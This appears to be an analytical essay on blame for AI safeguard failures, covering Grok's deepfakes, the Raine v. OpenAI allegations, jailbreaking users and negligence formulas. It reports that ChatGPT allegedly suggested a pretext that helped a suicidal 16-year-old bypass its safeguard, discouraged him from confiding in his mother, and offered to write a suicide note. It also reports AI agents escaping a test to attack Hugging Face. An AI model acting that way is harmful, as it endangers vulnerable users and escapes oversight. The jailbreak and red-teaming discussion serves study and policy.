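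It is unusually clear when the companies knew of the problem, because they told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they became aware of it on 28 December and began investigating that day. X started its crisis procedure, and the two companies searched for offending posts and took action against the users responsible. On 8 January xAI blocked @Grok from making sexualised images of identifiable people, and on 14 January it extended the block to the other versions of Grok. The commissioner judged a delay of more than ten days too long, given how many images people may have been making in the meantime.

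From 28 December, the companies knew what was happening and had complete control over the product. They could have stopped it with little disruption by switching off photo editing until they had a fix. A good filter may well take ten days to build, which would explain why there was none on 30 December, but not why photo editing was still running. Honest users would have lost a convenience for a week or two, while the people in the photographs stood to lose far more. The companies did make some effort, so they are less to blame than if they had ignored the problem, but deleting images after strangers have seen them protects the people in them much less than not making the images at all.

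The companies' share of the blame before 28 December is less clear, although the evidence does not favour them. In an assessment of Grok's privacy risks, xAI recognised that people could use such a system to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. It still rated the occasional production of sexualised deepfakes (realistic fake images of people) as a "low" risk because of its safeguards. It did not assess @Grok separately, even though that account published what it made. X had assessed only the older image model, and did not update the assessment until March 2026. Vergnolle adds that none of the three annual risk reports X had produced under European law discussed Grok as a risk. She also cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

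So xAI had foreseen this kind of harm but not its scale. It may be hard to judge whether xAI took due care against a harm it thought unlikely. It is much easier to judge what the companies did once they knew what was happening.

The Canadian commissioner found in June 2026 that both companies had broken the law, because they had not obtained valid consent from the people in the images and a reasonable person would consider the practice inappropriate. He also found that with forethought they could have built a safer tool "at a comparable cost and with comparable benefits". His office pointed out in *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) that he could not order them to do anything. The companies rejected his conclusions and said that they were taking all reasonable steps. They refused his recommendation to suspend the image tool,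 but added further safeguards and agreed to independent audits. They also told him that their earlier measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, though he noted that the original total was unclear.

Other authorities have yet to decide. The British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026. In October, it was still gathering evidence and had made no provisional finding on X's duties concerning illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The European Commission announced its own investigation on 26 January in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), and the outcome was still pending in December, according to Vergnolle.

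Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's AI companies in November 2026 over sexual deepfakes made with Grok. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the lawsuits as the first of their kind by American states. Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about their safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering Grok with such weak safeguards was itself unlawful, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). Neither court has ruled on these claims. One of Musk's companies has denied liability in a British lawmaker's separate suit over fake images of her, according to *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026).

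These proceedings depend on particular statutes, such as those on consent, consumer protection and the duties of online platforms. The companies could win some of them on grounds unrelated to whether they should have left the feature running.

### Why the guilt over Grok is joint

The companies told the Canadian commissioner that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate". *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (Indonesia Tribune, 2026) reports that X similarly warned at the start of January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that xAI sued a man in July, alleging that he had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children.

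A man who uploads a colleague's holiday photograph to an AI app and asks for a version without her clothes is responsible for the harm he does to her. He chose her, he knows she hasn't agreed, and he could close the app instead. He is no less guilty because the feature was easy to find or because thousands of others were using it.

But the companies must also answer for their own conduct, because "primary" does not mean "sole". They built the tool, ran it on their own computers and offered it as part of a business, which is roughly how the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada replied to them. The account that posted many of the images also belonged to xAI. This makes xAI's part closer to that of a print shop that takes an order for such a picture, prints it and displays it in the front window than to that of a firm that sells someone a camera.

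We can check that both are guilty by changing the facts about each in turn. If the user had been a nine-year-old who barely understood his request, he would bear little or no blame, but the companies would be no less at fault after 28 December. If the man had made his image within an hour of the button's launch, before anyone at xAI could have noticed a problem, he would be just as guilty, but the case against the companies would depend entirely on their earlier precautions. Each party's guilt depends on what that party knew and did. Their guilt is joint because both contributed to the same injury, whether or not they agreed to act together or deserve equal blame.

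### Harm that nobody could have foreseen

Suppose Asha asks a chatbot for a soup recipe to serve to a friend, and the recipe includes sesame oil. The friend has eaten sesame all her life but has recently become allergic to it without knowing, and she ends up in hospital. The developer, the chatbot and Asha all helped to cause this, since the friend would have been fine without the soup, but none of the people involved did anything wrong. Asha had asked her friend about allergies, the recipe was an ordinary one, and no sensible test of a chatbot would have revealed an allergy that the friend's own doctor didn't know about.

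Asha will probably feel terrible and visit her friend in hospital. That is a decent response to having been part of someone's misfortune, but it isn't an admission of fault, and treating it as one would be cruel. It also wouldn't help to look for a culprit at the company, because the developer could only rule out such accidents by stopping the chatbot from discussing food.

Someone could be to blame if the details were slightly different. If the friend had mentioned a sesame allergy and Asha had forgotten, Asha would have been careless. If Asha had typed the allergy into the chatbot and it had suggested sesame anyway, we would want to know how often that happened and whether the developer had tested for it.

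Companies have an obvious motive to describe their failures as accidents of this sort, and they nearly always can, because a harm described in enough detail looks unforeseeable. But xAI only needed to foresee that people would make sexual images of others without their consent, and it had written something very like that in its own risk assessment. In Asha's case, a broader description would not have put anyone on guard, because "someone may react badly to a common ingredient" is true of almost any recipe.

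### The marks of a clear case

Guilt is clear when the person or company responsible intended the harm or knew about it, had control over their own conduct or, in a company's case, over the product, had no good excuse or justification, and could easily have avoided the harm. These conditions overlap, since someone acting under threat has both an excuse and no easy alternative. Someone who doesn't meet all of them may still be to blame, as careless people often are, but showing this takes an argument.

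Neil, who used a chatbot to defraud the pensioner Joan of £40,000, meets all four conditions. He stated his purpose, two refusals reminded him that the fraud was wrong, nobody forced him, and he could have left Joan alone.

Now suppose Neil did not know the fraud was real. A client hired him to write the messages and told him Joan was the client's aunt, and the family was harmlessly testing whether she could spot a scam. Neil thought this a little odd but asked no questions. In this version he does not intend to rob anyone, so we have to ask whether he should have checked. Guerrero could blame him for ignoring a risk he had noticed. Zimmerman could blame him only if he had knowingly done wrong at some point, perhaps by deciding not to ask because he feared the answer.

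Suppose instead that Neil knew what he was doing but had less control. Some medicines for Parkinson's disease can cause compulsive gambling, and Neil, who takes one, stole from Joan to pay for his bets. It is reasonable to argue that he could not help himself. It is also reasonable to reply that his compulsion was to gamble, not to steal, and that composing a series of careful lies takes considerable self-control. How responsible he is depends on medical facts that a chat log won't contain.

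Or suppose Neil is a prisoner of a criminal gang that beats workers who fail to bring in enough money. He intends to deceive Joan and is competent, but he has a serious excuse. Most of us would not expect him to accept a severe beating to protect a stranger's savings. If the gang threatened only to dock his wages, we would expect him to refuse. People will disagree about how serious a threat between these two must be to excuse him.

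Having an easy alternative matters most for the company. Suppose its own tests showed that the chatbot would write such messages for anyone who asked, and it had a filter ready that would stop nearly all of them while rarely blocking an honest letter. Leaving the filter off would clearly be wrong. But suppose the only filter that worked also blocked many of the letters that hospitals, charities and grandchildren send to old people about money. The company would have the same knowledge and control, but it would now have to weigh one group's savings against another group's ordinary business. Leaving the filter off might still be wrong, but that conclusion would need an argument.

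The changes to Neil's story don't affect the company's choice about the filter. If a gang was beating him, we may excuse him and blame the gang, but the company must still explain why it left a good filter off. If the filter would have done more harm than good, the company has a defence, but this doesn't excuse Neil if he acted freely.

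## Judging the user who gets around a safeguard

Neil's case was easy to judge partly because the chatbot refused him twice before he lied to it. But not everyone who gets around a safeguard means harm. The Reuters reporters also lied to chatbots, as do bored students and people in despair.

### What getting around a safeguard shows

Anyone judging a user who got around a safeguard needs to check whether the user met a refusal, understood it and carried on regardless, because people usually infer all three.

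Some users are never refused. A woman who asks a chatbot about an embarrassing infection "for a friend" gives a false reason because she is embarrassed, and she may not know that any safeguard exists. Someone who copies a trick from a website into his first message has not been refused either, but he must expect to be, since he would otherwise have no use for the trick.

Others reasonably think a refusal is a mistake, since chatbots sometimes turn down harmless requests. A historian who asks for a translation of a Nazi pamphlet and is refused will probably assume the refusal is an error, and rewording the request is a sensible response. Nobody at the company has considered her request and rejected it. The refusal still changes her position a little, because she can no longer say it never crossed her mind that the request might be dangerous.

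Persistence shows that a person wanted the answer, but not why. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 100,000 users, of whom 100 are fraudsters who all get around its safeguard and 1,000 are curious people who do so for fun. A user picked at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a fraudster, while a user who got around the safeguard has a 1 in 11 chance. The company therefore has good reason to look more closely at him, but not to call him a criminal, since he is still ten times as likely to be harmless as to be a fraudster.

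Proof of bad intent usually comes from something else in the record. Neil, for example, had already stated his purpose, and he later sent the messages to Joan. No such evidence is needed when a man keeps rewording a request for a naked picture of a named colleague, because it is hard to think of an innocent use for the picture.

Getting around the safeguard is mostly evidence of the user's guilt and adds little to it. The refusals Neil met matter because, after them, he can't use the excuse that he acted without thinking.

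### Five people with the same trick

Suppose Neil's lie works for anybody. Ben, a student, uses it to see whether he can get the scam messages, then reads and deletes them. Ingrid, a safety researcher, uses it to test how well the safeguard works. Carl sells the exact wording to strangers. Leah, who is 15 and in despair, uses a similar lie to get information she could use to hurt herself.

| Person | What they knew | What they intended | What they could control |
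|---|---|---|---|
| Neil, a fraudster | The chatbot was supposed to refuse, and Joan would lose her savings | To take her money | Everything he did, including whether to send the messages |
| Ben, who is curious | The chatbot was supposed to refuse | To see whether he could do it | What he did with the messages |
| Ingrid, a researcher | The weakness could hurt people if nobody fixed it | To get it fixed | How she tested, whom she told and when |
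| Carl, who sells jailbreaks | Some buyers would be fraudsters, though not which ones | To make money | Whether to sell, but not what buyers did next |
| Leah, a child in crisis | Perhaps that the chatbot was supposed to refuse, with a poor grasp of what was at stake | Often mixed: she may want help as well as harm | Much less than the others, because of her age and her distress |

Ben has done very little wrong. He broke a rule he had agreed to and told a lie, but he told it to a machine and nobody relied on it. This is about as serious as walking through a door marked "staff only" to see what is behind it. It would have been worse if he had coaxed out something much more dangerous than a scam letter, such as instructions for a weapon, and left it on a shared laptop. We could then blame him for carelessness, even though he wished nobody any harm.

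### Why good-faith testers need protection

Ingrid has done something useful. She invented the pensioner in her test, kept no more of the output than she needed, told the company privately and gave it time to respond. Yet if the company's rules forbid bypassing safeguards for any reason, it could close her account or even sue her.

Such a rule deters good-faith researchers, whose universities' lawyers read terms of use closely, but not fraudsters, who ignore them. Outside testing is also one of the few independent checks on a company's safeguards, and it led Google to retrain Gemini. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue, or close the accounts of, researchers who test in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly.

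Ordinary computer security offers a partial precedent. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the country's main anti-hacking law. Companies can still sue researchers, so a similar policy would give Ingrid only some of the protection she needs.

Protection should depend on what people do, not on their job titles, because fraudsters may call themselves researchers. The Department of Justice took this approach when it said that someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owner is not acting in good faith, even if he calls it research. A company may prefer to choose its own testers, and it should have some, but it could leave out the people most likely to embarrass it.

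Protection for testing should not cover every use of the results. If Ingrid posted the working trick on the day she found it, she would expose pensioners to fraud just to be first, and her good motives would only partly excuse her.

### Selling and publishing jailbreaks

Carl is complicit in a way that Ben is not, because he sold the trick knowing that some of his customers would be people like Neil. This is so even though buyers make their own choices and Neil, if he buys the trick, is fully responsible for robbing Joan. Carl is more to blame if he advertises to fraudsters or helps buyers who run into difficulty. Microsoft alleges something close to this about the Storm-2139 network.

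Carl's defence resembles one that developers use, since they also supply strangers with something a few will abuse. Anyone who rejects the defence from a developer should hesitate to accept it from Carl. His version is weaker than most developers', because a ready-made trick for getting a chatbot to write scam letters has hardly any honest uses, while the chatbot itself has many.

Publishing a jailbreak free of charge is harder to judge. Suppose Ingrid reports the weakness, waits three months, sends two reminders and hears nothing. She then publishes a general description without the wording. Some fraudsters may work out the rest, but customers learn that the safeguard is poor, and publicity may be the only thing that makes the company act. It would be hard to blame her. Somebody who posts the full wording on the first day to win applause has no such justification. Informed people disagree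 about the cases in between, mainly because they disagree about how quickly criminals learn from such posts and how often companies ignore private warnings.

### Children and people in crisis

Leah may have typed almost exactly what Ben typed, but her age and distress affect how responsible she is. If responsibility depends on a person's capacities, as Hart and Raz thought, someone whose judgement is still developing is less responsible than an adult who does the same thing. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), when it barred the death penalty for crimes committed by people under 18. The majority thought teenagers were less mature than adults and more open to outside pressure.

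People with reduced responsibility can still deserve some blame. A 16-year-old boy who gets around a safeguard to make a naked picture of a classmate understands well enough that she would be horrified, so we should blame him, though less than we would blame a man of 40.

A crisis can impair an adult's control as well. It may narrow her attention until she cannot see alternatives that are obvious to others and that she might see herself the next day. The degree of impairment varies, and a late-night message is weak evidence of it. Persistence counted against Neil, but in her case it may be a symptom of the crisis.

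Blame is an odd response to Leah, because the person she might hurt is herself. When people say that she "misused" the chatbot, they are usually trying to show that somebody else is not responsible, rather than to condemn her.

### The allegations in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. (In the United States, anyone having suicidal thoughts can call or text 988.) That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), contains their account of his conversations with ChatGPT, and its claims remain allegations.

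Adam started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. By late autumn he was confiding in it about his anxiety and about suicide. His parents allege that the chatbot sometimes gave him crisis resources but also gave detailed answers to his questions about methods. They say it told him it was wise not to open up to his mother for now, and offered to help him write a suicide note. By March, they allege, he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. Its memory feature had recorded that he was 16. OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, but the system did not end the conversations or alert his parents.

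One exchange in March 2025 is important for judging what Adam did. According to his parents, ChatGPT told him that it could help if he had a certain innocent reason for asking, and that it was also there for him if his reasons were personal. When he asked a further question, it first gave him crisis resources instead of an answer. He then claimed the innocent reason, and it answered. His parents argue that ChatGPT itself taught him how to get past its safeguard.

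They also quote from his last conversation, in which he did not give that reason. ChatGPT told him "I know what you're asking" and, they allege, then gave him technical help.

In their lawsuit, the parents blame OpenAI's design choices for all this. They allege that the company's written rules required the model to refuse requests about self-harm but also to assume that users meant well, and forbade it to ask what they intended. They also allege that OpenAI designed the product to encourage emotional dependence and rushed its release.

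### OpenAI's answer and the family's reply

OpenAI answered in court on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. OpenAI added that Adam had told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly asked people he trusted for help and that they had ignored him.

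The company also claimed that Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused or contributed to the harm, according to PC Gamer. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* lists three rules that OpenAI says he broke. He needed a parent's permission to use ChatGPT, and he was not allowed to use it for suicide or self-harm or to bypass its safety measures. According to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, the company also cited limited liability in its defence.

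The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its rules by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". He added that OpenAI had twice changed the model's rules to require it to discuss self-harm, and that the company had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life.

The two sides also disagree about the evidence. OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the parents had quoted selected parts of the chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

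Some of the figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The parents count 1,275 times that ChatGPT mentioned suicide and 213 times that Adam did, but a message urging him to call a helpline could count as a mention. OpenAI's 100 referrals are a point in its favour, but the total does not show what else was in those replies, or what ChatGPT wrote when it made no referral. We would need to read the referrals in context to know whether ChatGPT also helped Adam do what they were meant to prevent.

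Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts also leave the question of causation open, because they may have been one cause of his death and the chatbot's replies another. His earlier thoughts would help OpenAI more if the transcripts showed that the replies made no difference to what he did.

### The coordinated California cases

On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the coordination of 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431. Coordination is a California procedure for bringing similar cases from different counties before one judge. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported coordination and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a coordinating judge took over.

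That judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. The cases do not all concern suicide. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) mentions allegations that ChatGPT reinforced people's delusions.

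By 1 December 2026 the proceeding against OpenAI included 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest plaintiffs is Charbel Habib, from Lebanon, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that the families are still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

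A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt it from strict product liability. The answer could decide some of these claims, but it matters little morally, because a carelessly run service can hurt people as badly as a faulty product, and its provider may be just as much to blame.

In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgement while the facts emerge in court. That is a fair request about what passed between Adam and ChatGPT, but we can still ask what would follow if either side's account were true.

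### Do terms of use make the user responsible?

OpenAI has a serious argument for relying on its terms, though doing so has attracted much scorn. A company with hundreds of millions of users cannot supervise them all, but it can publish fair rules and let people decide whether to accept them. If a gym member agrees to stay off a machine under repair, then climbs over the barrier and hurts himself, we would think the injury was largely his own doing.

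The argument works in the gym case because the man saw the barrier, understood the danger and could easily have used another machine. His signature on the membership form adds little. If the gym had left the broken machine plugged in with no barrier and mentioned it only on page nine of the form, we would blame the gym. So terms of use matter morally mainly when they work as a warning, reaching a person who can understand them in time to act on them.

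They cannot bind outsiders. Joan never agreed to anything, so the company cannot answer her complaint by pointing to Neil's promise. Neil gave the company a grievance against him when he broke that promise, but he did not change the company's duties to other people.

Adam had agreed to the terms, but he was 16, and California law generally lets minors cancel their contracts because they may not understand them. A rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm could not have done much to protect him either, since the prospect of breaching a contract is unlikely to deter a boy who is thinking of ending his life.

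Of the three rules, the one requiring parental permission best supports OpenAI's defense, because it is meant to involve an adult who can judge the risks. If Adam ignored it, his parents lost a chance to intervene. But the rule could protect him only if somebody told his parents about the danger or checked that they had agreed. The Raines allege that OpenAI did not adequately warn of the risks to vulnerable minors. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, five months after Adam died.

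OpenAI's rules may also undermine part of its defence, because it is hard to maintain that nobody could have foreseen a use the company had expressly forbidden. This is not quite a contradiction in a legal defence, since lawyers routinely list every argument that might succeed, and "and/or" lets them drop some. For a moral judgement, though, we have to choose, and the rule is good evidence that OpenAI had foreseen this kind of use.

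### Was Adam's false reason a jailbreak?

On a literal reading, it probably was. If the parents' account is right, ChatGPT resisted until Adam said something untrue, then gave him what it had been withholding. Neil's conversation followed the same pattern. OpenAI can add that many people who give such a reason are telling the truth, and that a chatbot that treated them all as liars would be useless to them.

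The best reply is that ChatGPT had a lot of information about this user. The parents allege that he had already told it about his suicidal thoughts and that it had suggested the innocent reason itself. A shop assistant who tells a child that buyers must be 18, then encourages him to say he is, can't reasonably claim that he tricked her. Believing a stranger's story is also different from believing the same story from someone who has spent months describing his despair.

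The full transcripts could weaken this reply. They might show that Adam had been inventing his own reasons for months, despite firm refusals, before ChatGPT suggested one. OpenAI could then fairly say that its safeguard was harder to defeat than the complaint implies. The transcripts might instead show that he seldom needed a false reason, as his parents' extracts from the last conversation suggest, and then his earlier lie would explain only some of the help he received.

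Neither finding would make Adam much like Neil. Neil lied to rob someone else, and he was a competent adult who could have stopped at any time. Adam's lie is evidence about how the safeguard failed, but we can infer little about his character from it, except that he was in great distress and wanted an answer. We can therefore accept that he got around a safeguard, in the ordinary sense, without concluding that this makes him responsible for what followed.

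### Can a safeguard fail because of the weakness it exists for?

A safeguard against fraud protects people like Joan from people like Neil, but a safeguard against self-harm protects the user from himself, at a time when he may badly want to get past it. If a pool owner puts up a fence to keep small children out and a small child climbs over it, it would be absurd for the owner to blame the child for wanting to reach the water, because that is why the pool needed a fence. Likewise, if a suicidal user's persistence were a complete defence for the company, the company would have a duty to protect only the people who did not need the safeguard.

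An English case supports this reasoning. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), a man died by suicide in a police cell after officers who knew he was at risk failed to take a proper precaution. The police argued that his own deliberate act had caused his death. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, rejected this as a complete defence because the police had a duty to guard against that very act. The court did reduce the compensation to reflect his share in causing the death.

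OpenAI could point out that the police had locked the man up, controlled his surroundings and accepted a duty to protect him, whereas Adam was at home and ChatGPT was one of many influences on him. This difference makes OpenAI's duty less extensive than a jailer's, but does not remove it. The company offered a product that talked to teenagers about their feelings at any hour, and it knew that some of them would be suicidal.

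A better objection is that the argument, if pressed too far, would condemn every safeguard that fails. A child may climb a fence that was as high as anyone could reasonably ask for. A patient may die in a good hospital despite sensible precautions, and we don't automatically blame the nurses. If a company were held responsible for every such failure, it might stop its chatbot from discussing suicide at all, and some people would no longer get the kind reply and helpline number they get now.

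I think this objection succeeds against anyone who would convict OpenAI merely because its safeguard failed.

Adam's persistence does not excuse OpenAI. If a pool owner is not to blame when a child gets in, that is because the fence was good enough, not because the child wanted to swim. Likewise, OpenAI's defence has to be that it took due care to protect users like Adam, given what it knew about them and about the weaknesses of its safeguards.

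## Judging the developer whose safeguard failed

A developer whose safeguard has failed needs to show that it took due care. The failure alone doesn't settle this, because good safeguards sometimes fail and a poor one may go for years without anybody testing it. Five questions help, and it is best to take them in this order:

1. Was harm of this kind foreseeable?
2. What precautions against it existed at the time?
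3. What would they have cost, and who would have paid?
4. Which of them did the developer take?
5. What did the developer tell the public?

If nobody could have expected the harm, as with Asha's soup, there is little point in asking about precautions. The best evidence of foresight is often something the developer wrote, as when xAI listed sexual deepfakes among Grok's risks. California relies on such evidence against OpenAI. In July 2026 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, got out of an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and notes that OpenAI had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings make it hard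 for OpenAI to claim it never considered the danger. But a warning is only evidence of foresight, and companies would stop publishing warnings if we treated every one as a confession.

We should count only precautions that existed when the developer could still have used them. A filter invented in 2026 doesn't show that anyone was careless in 2024. When deciding whether the developer should have taken a precaution, we should consider the trouble it would have caused honest users as well as what it would have cost the company. We should judge the developer's public statements separately, because a company can take every sensible precaution and still lie about how well those precautions work.

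### Learned Hand's rule

Suppose the harm was foreseeable and the developer left out a precaution that might have prevented it. Was that careless? Lawyers often turn to a rule named after the American judge Learned Hand, under which omitting a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, L is the loss if the harm occurs, and P is how much the precaution would reduce the probability of that loss.

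Suppose the company behind Neil's chatbot faces a 20% chance that a gang will use it over the next year to rob 500 pensioners of £40,000 each, a total of £20 million. Stronger filtering would cut the chance to 5%, so P is 0.15 and P × L is £3 million. Leaving the filtering out is negligent if it costs £2 million, but not if it costs £8 million, which is more than the expected loss it would prevent.

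Under the rule, the company must act as a sensible person would if she had to pay for both the filter and the pensioners' losses. This is a large part of the rule's appeal, because a company that pays for the filter but not for the fraud will be tempted to do without the filter.

### A degree of blame

Hand's rule gives a yes or a no. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, propose a score between 0 and 1 instead. They compare what someone did with something else that person could have done:

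degree of blameworthiness = D × (N − C) / N

D is how much more likely the harm was given what the company did than under the alternative, or 0 if the alternative would not have made the harm less likely. C is how much more the alternative would have cost, or 0 if it would have cost no more. N is a number we choose, and it must be larger than the cost of any available option. The larger N is, the less a high cost counts as an excuse. If the company had several alternatives, we work out the score for each and keep the highest.

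The discount for cost is meant for cases like Bob's. Bob could have saved Tom's life only by giving up his own, and he did nothing. Tom was certain to die if Bob did nothing and certain to live if Bob sacrificed himself, so D is 1, its maximum. But we don't normally blame people for refusing to sacrifice their lives, and the discount brings Bob's score close to 0 if N is only slightly larger than the cost of his life.

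In the filtering example, D is 0.15. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure cost by the agent's own preferences, but money is a good enough measure here. If we set N at £10 million, the score for leaving out the £2 million filter is 0.15 × (10 − 2) / 10, or 0.12. For the £8 million filter it is 0.15 × (10 − 8) / 10, or 0.03.

| Cost of the filter | Hand's rule | Score if N is £10 million | Score if N is £100 million |
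|---|---|---|---|
| £2 million | Negligent, since 2 is less than 3 | 0.12 | 0.147 |
| £8 million | Not negligent, since 8 is more than 3 | 0.03 | 0.138 |

A score of 0.12 is high in this case, because the filter would have lowered the chance of the fraud by only 15 percentage points, which caps the score at 0.15. The scores are more useful for comparing decisions than as marks out of one. They also depend heavily on N. The extra expense removes three-quarters of the blame when N is £10 million, but hardly any when N is £100 million. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the size of the discount is "somewhat subjective".

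### What the two tests leave out

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula doesn't include the size of the loss. Suppose the gang would take £40 from each pensioner instead of £40,000. The total loss falls to £20,000 and P × L to £3,000, so Hand's rule would not require the company to spend £2 million on a filter. The company's score, however, is still 0.12 unless we change N. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect N to vary with the situation, so we could choose a larger N for graver harms, but then we would be making much of the judgement ourselves, when the formula was meant to help with it.

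Hand's rule has the opposite weakness. It includes the loss but gives every pound the same weight, whoever loses it. The £40,000 may be everything Joan has, while losing it might make no difference to the company. The rule also treats a company that refused to spend £2.9 million the same as one that refused to spend £100, though most of us would think much worse of the second.

Both tests can give the wrong answer if they leave out harm to legitimate users. A strict filter also blocks some honest letters about money, which is called over-refusal. Suppose this costs charities and other senders £1.5 million in wasted time and missed donations. Leaving out the filter is negligent if B is only the company's bill of £2 million, but not if B includes everyone's costs, which total £3.5 million. B should include everyone's costs, because otherwise the rule would require companies to protect some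 members of the public no matter how much others lost. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, cost depends on what the agent cares about, so over-refusal counts only if the company cares about its users or we add it ourselves. Adding it lowers the score from 0.12 to about 0.10.

We can also misjudge a company by considering too few alternatives. Even if it proves that the best safeguard was too expensive, it may have been negligent in not using a simpler one. Suppose the full filter costs £8 million, but a simpler one costs £500,000 and would cut the chance of the fraud from 20% to 10%. The company was entitled to reject the full filter, but it was still negligent because the simpler one would have prevented an expected loss of £2 million for a quarter of that sum. Its score rises from 0.03 to 0.095, since we keep the highest result.

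Neither calculation depends on whether anyone was robbed. That is reasonable if we are judging the decision, but responsibility for the loss also requires a causal link, as Beckers insists. If Neil's messages to Joan were so ordinary that even the stronger filter would have let them through, the company was careless to leave the filter out, but its carelessness did not cause her to lose her savings.

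### How reliable safeguards are now

Real developers don't know the probabilities this precisely, but outsiders have begun to measure how well safeguards hold up. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 advanced systems since November 2023 and found weaknesses in every one. But the strongest safeguards are becoming much harder to defeat, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. For certain kinds of malicious request, the institute's experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as to jailbreak another released six months earlier.

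Similarly, a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that methods for training models to resist attacks had improved during the year, but that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. Few fraudsters are that skilled, but developers may guard less carefully against fraud than against weapons, and some chatbots wrote scam emails for Reuters with little resistance.

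Safeguards also vary greatly between companies. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions, measuring how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards held on two models and were broken on each of the other two for under $300. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard that includes only defences some developers already use in their products.

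No safeguard is perfect, but given these results, two of the four companies cannot claim that nobody knew how to do better. They might still have a defence if the stronger safeguards have serious drawbacks. For example, those safeguards might turn away far more honest chemists and security engineers, and we would need to know how often this happens before condemning the companies that did without them.

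A company that does what its rivals do may still not be taking due care, since a whole industry can be careless. Kolt (2024) argues that AI developers generally underinvest in safety because they are under pressure to outdo one another and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their systems cause. If he is right, we can use a comparison with other companies to show that a developer fell short, but not that it did enough.

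### Can anyone be blamed for failing to do the impossible?

People are not to blame for failing to do the impossible. A developer might argue that it is therefore not to blame when its safeguard fails, since nobody can build one that never fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula respects the principle. In one of their cases, six people are about to die, and pulling a lever would give only one of them a chance of survival. Someone who doesn't pull it bears some blame for that one death but none for the other five.

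Even if the developer could not have built a perfect safeguard, it could have declined to release the product, released it later, offered it only to customers it had checked, or left out the most dangerous feature. Similarly, someone whose poor eyesight makes it unsafe for him to drive at night is to blame if he does so, even though he isn't to blame for his eyesight.

Companies sometimes hold products back. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and then limited public access to the model. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) mention this case in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*. They apply the medical principle of doing no harm to hacking tools and conclude that a developer should withhold a tool that helps attackers significantly more than it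 helps defenders. They acknowledge that this conflicts with a tradition among security experts of publishing everything.

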